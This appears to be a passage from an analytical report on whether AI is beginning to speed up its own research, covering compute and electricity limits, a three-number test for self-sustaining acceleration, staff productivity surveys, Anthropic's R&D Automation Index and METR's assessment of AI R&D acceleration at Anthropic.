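There is also some doubt about what would be exploding. Ord notes that most of these models track efficiency, so they describe a rapid rise in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. Some measures of ability could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on certain tasks becomes infinite when it stops making any, but the system might still be unable to do other tasks.

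### Factories and power stations

Hardware growth would again limit software progress if that progress requires experiments near the scale of the largest models. With θ close to zero, research effort can grow only as fast as computing, and in the long run software improves at r times that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling about every ten months. With r at 1, software efficiency would also rise 2.3-fold a year, somewhat less than the threefold rise that Ho and Whitfill use for recent years. Replacing every human researcher would make little difference. If companies stopped adding chips, software progress would gradually slow.

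Companies cannot sustain the recent growth in chips for long by spending more. If OpenAI's budget for research computing grew from $1 billion in 2024 at the 3.7-fold annual rate in Ho and Whitfill's data, it would reach about $670 billion in 2029, or more than 2% of American output. Better chips would provide the same computing for less money, but Ord mentions that some improvements in chipmaking, such as a successor to the extreme ultraviolet light that prints the smallest circuits, may take decades to develop. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but people would still have to build and test the machines unless robots could do that too.

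Electricity is a similar constraint. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts, so the 10 million H100s in Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary company would draw about 7 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. If such a company doubled its computing every ten months with the same chip, it would need more than the world's present electricity supply, which averages about 3,500 gigawatts, after nine doublings, or seven and a half years. If chips halved the energy per calculation every three years, its power use would double every 14 months instead, and it would pass that supply in a little over ten years. The last of those doublings would require building, within 14 months, enough power stations to generate half as much electricity as the whole world does now.

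## Has AI begun to speed up research enough to sustain the loop?

Estimates of the returns to software research describe what would happen once AI did all the work. In 2026, people still direct most AI research, with a great deal of help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues devised a test for this intermediate stage. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI helps enough for AI progress to keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. A company could pass the test before AI had taken over every research task, or fail it even with fully automated research if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

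### A test with three numbers

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first number, r, to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, 1% more computing power for training went with about 0.065 more points, and they assume that 1% better algorithms would add the same. That makes the third number 6.5 in their units.

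They have almost no evidence for the second number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The minimum is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point of capability must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Suppose researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%, which eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient. Each turn of the loop then adds as much as the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises effort by 9%. At that rate, the second turn adds only about 0.56%, the third adds 0.32%, and all the turns together come to about 2.3%. By this estimate, AI is already more than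 doubling the eventual effect of each improvement, but progress would still slow down if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing.

### Where the 9% comes from

The estimate covers the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential experiment found that it slowed experienced open-source developers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold over the same period, research would have had to become about ten times as productive.

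The fourfold figure was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, according to the news site gentic.news. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier finding that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

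Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it applies only to people's work, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of developing a model. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing were 1, making staff four times as productive would raise research effort 1.6-fold.

It is disputed how much more productive staff must become to double overall progress. Anthropic claimed that doubling its own progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that making staff about five times as fast would be enough. It puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures timelines model at around eight, which a one-third weight on labour also implies.

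The 9% figure may be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and the test concerns the next point. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, each of those would have raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point raises productivity by more than the one before, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

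### How firm is the 15%?

The threshold depends on r, which depends on how quickly algorithms have improved, and researchers can only estimate that rate. In the table, research inputs triple every year, while the growth of software efficiency varies across the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite. The last two columns show the strength of the loop, which has to exceed 1.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Needed per point | Strength at 9% a point | Strength at 4% a point |
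|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1 | 15% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

At the highest estimate, a response of 9% a point would already be enough. At the lowest, it would be nowhere near.

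The growth of research inputs is also partly a guess, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues base the threefold figure on staff and chips, and assume that companies still spend little on using AI as researchers. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If spending on AI researchers is no longer small, inputs have recently grown faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

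The third number is based on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more chips do. But past algorithms have helped most in very large training runs, so the same discoveries might add less than 0.065 points per 1% if companies stopped adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, though, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

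A company that failed the test could still see its progress accelerate, because the calculation leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at AI companies.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds little independent support.

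### Could AI get better only at improving AI?

Passing the test would not guarantee faster progress in other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capability, which helps it do economically useful work. The test covers only narrow capability. Most useful work, like biology, gives AI much slower feedback than changes to its own software do, so the loop could speed up without making AI much better at running a clinical trial or managing a building site.

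Broad capability accelerates only if it keeps gaining enough from each improvement in algorithms. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 10% less time than the one before but adds 20% less broad capability, progress in software efficiency speeds up by 11% with every doubling, while progress in broad capability slows down by 11%.

Even the narrow loop could stall after a spurt if AI improves only some of the algorithms involved, because the others would then limit overall progress. Some programs also have little room to get faster. One that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

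Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. An AI system optimized to raise its score on a narrow test might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

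Companies have so far reported little sign of broad gains from AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A narrow acceleration in research could therefore be under way without most firms noticing. But it would do little to support the general case for automating idea production unless the resulting AI could also find new ideas in fields such as medicine and energy.

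### What the laboratories count

AI companies mostly publish figures on how much they use AI. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people checking the code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can show what a system can do but not how much it speeds up AI development.

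In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and graded its AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

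By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none reached AL5. Epoch AI, which developed the scale, has also listed more than 60 AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5, but calls this a first attempt.

The index measures how people and AI divide the work, so it doesn't directly measure the strength of the loop. If AI did 26% of research tasks alone and didn't help with the rest, research effort could rise at most 1.8-fold under the ceiling formula for weak links with θ at 0.5. The real gain could be larger, since AI helps with most other tasks too, or smaller, since people still have to supervise the 26%.

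The speed of the change is more informative. At Anthropic, the share of work that AI did not lead fell by about a quarter in six months. In American business as a whole, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year. If supervision took no time, automation at Anthropic's pace could keep up with AI labour growing about threefold a year, again with θ at 0.5. That pace may not last, because the tasks automated first may have been the easiest.

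A METR experiment comes closer to measuring the loop because it examined how much more progress AI agents make in research when more money is spent on them. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people also compete to train quickly. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1% improvement had cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham, who also worked on the experiment, compares this to picking the apples on the lowest branches.

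The result comes from one problem, and the agents' curve comes from a single run. Newer systems might keep improving for longer. Still, the result suggests that a company can't yet get steadily more research just by paying for more AI work. System cards, the documents companies publish about new models, also report mixed results. Models often beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a problem with a clear score, but they rarely solve complicated debugging problems. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

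### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure. For the assessment, Anthropic let researchers examine internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interview its staff.

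According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further.

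The August and November figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. A company can also progress faster because it has hired people, bought chips or trained a larger model. METR's judgement that AI was responsible for most of the gain therefore matters most for the loop, but it is also the hardest part to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help competitors move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

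The estimated acceleration also depends on which models and dates are compared. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's analysis earlier in 2026 showed its models gaining points 1.86 times as fast if the trend broke at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it broke at Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The case for continued acceleration relies on including models that Anthropic has not released.

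The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One new training method could have an effect about as large as the one METR found. If AI has given research a similar one-time boost, progress could be much faster for a while without continuing to speed up.

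The findings are still evidence against forecasts that AI would have sped up research only slightly by now. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little or no human help, less than a year away. That forecast is weak because it assumes a short and uncertain trend will continue even when AI has to take over the tasks it currently does worst.

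Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

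The pace of progress and the share of work that AI leads don't provide the missing number in Cunningham and colleagues' test. A company could estimate it by randomly giving some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing how much each group discovered. If the models were two points apart, the teams with the newer one would have to do about a third more research for the company to reach the threshold.
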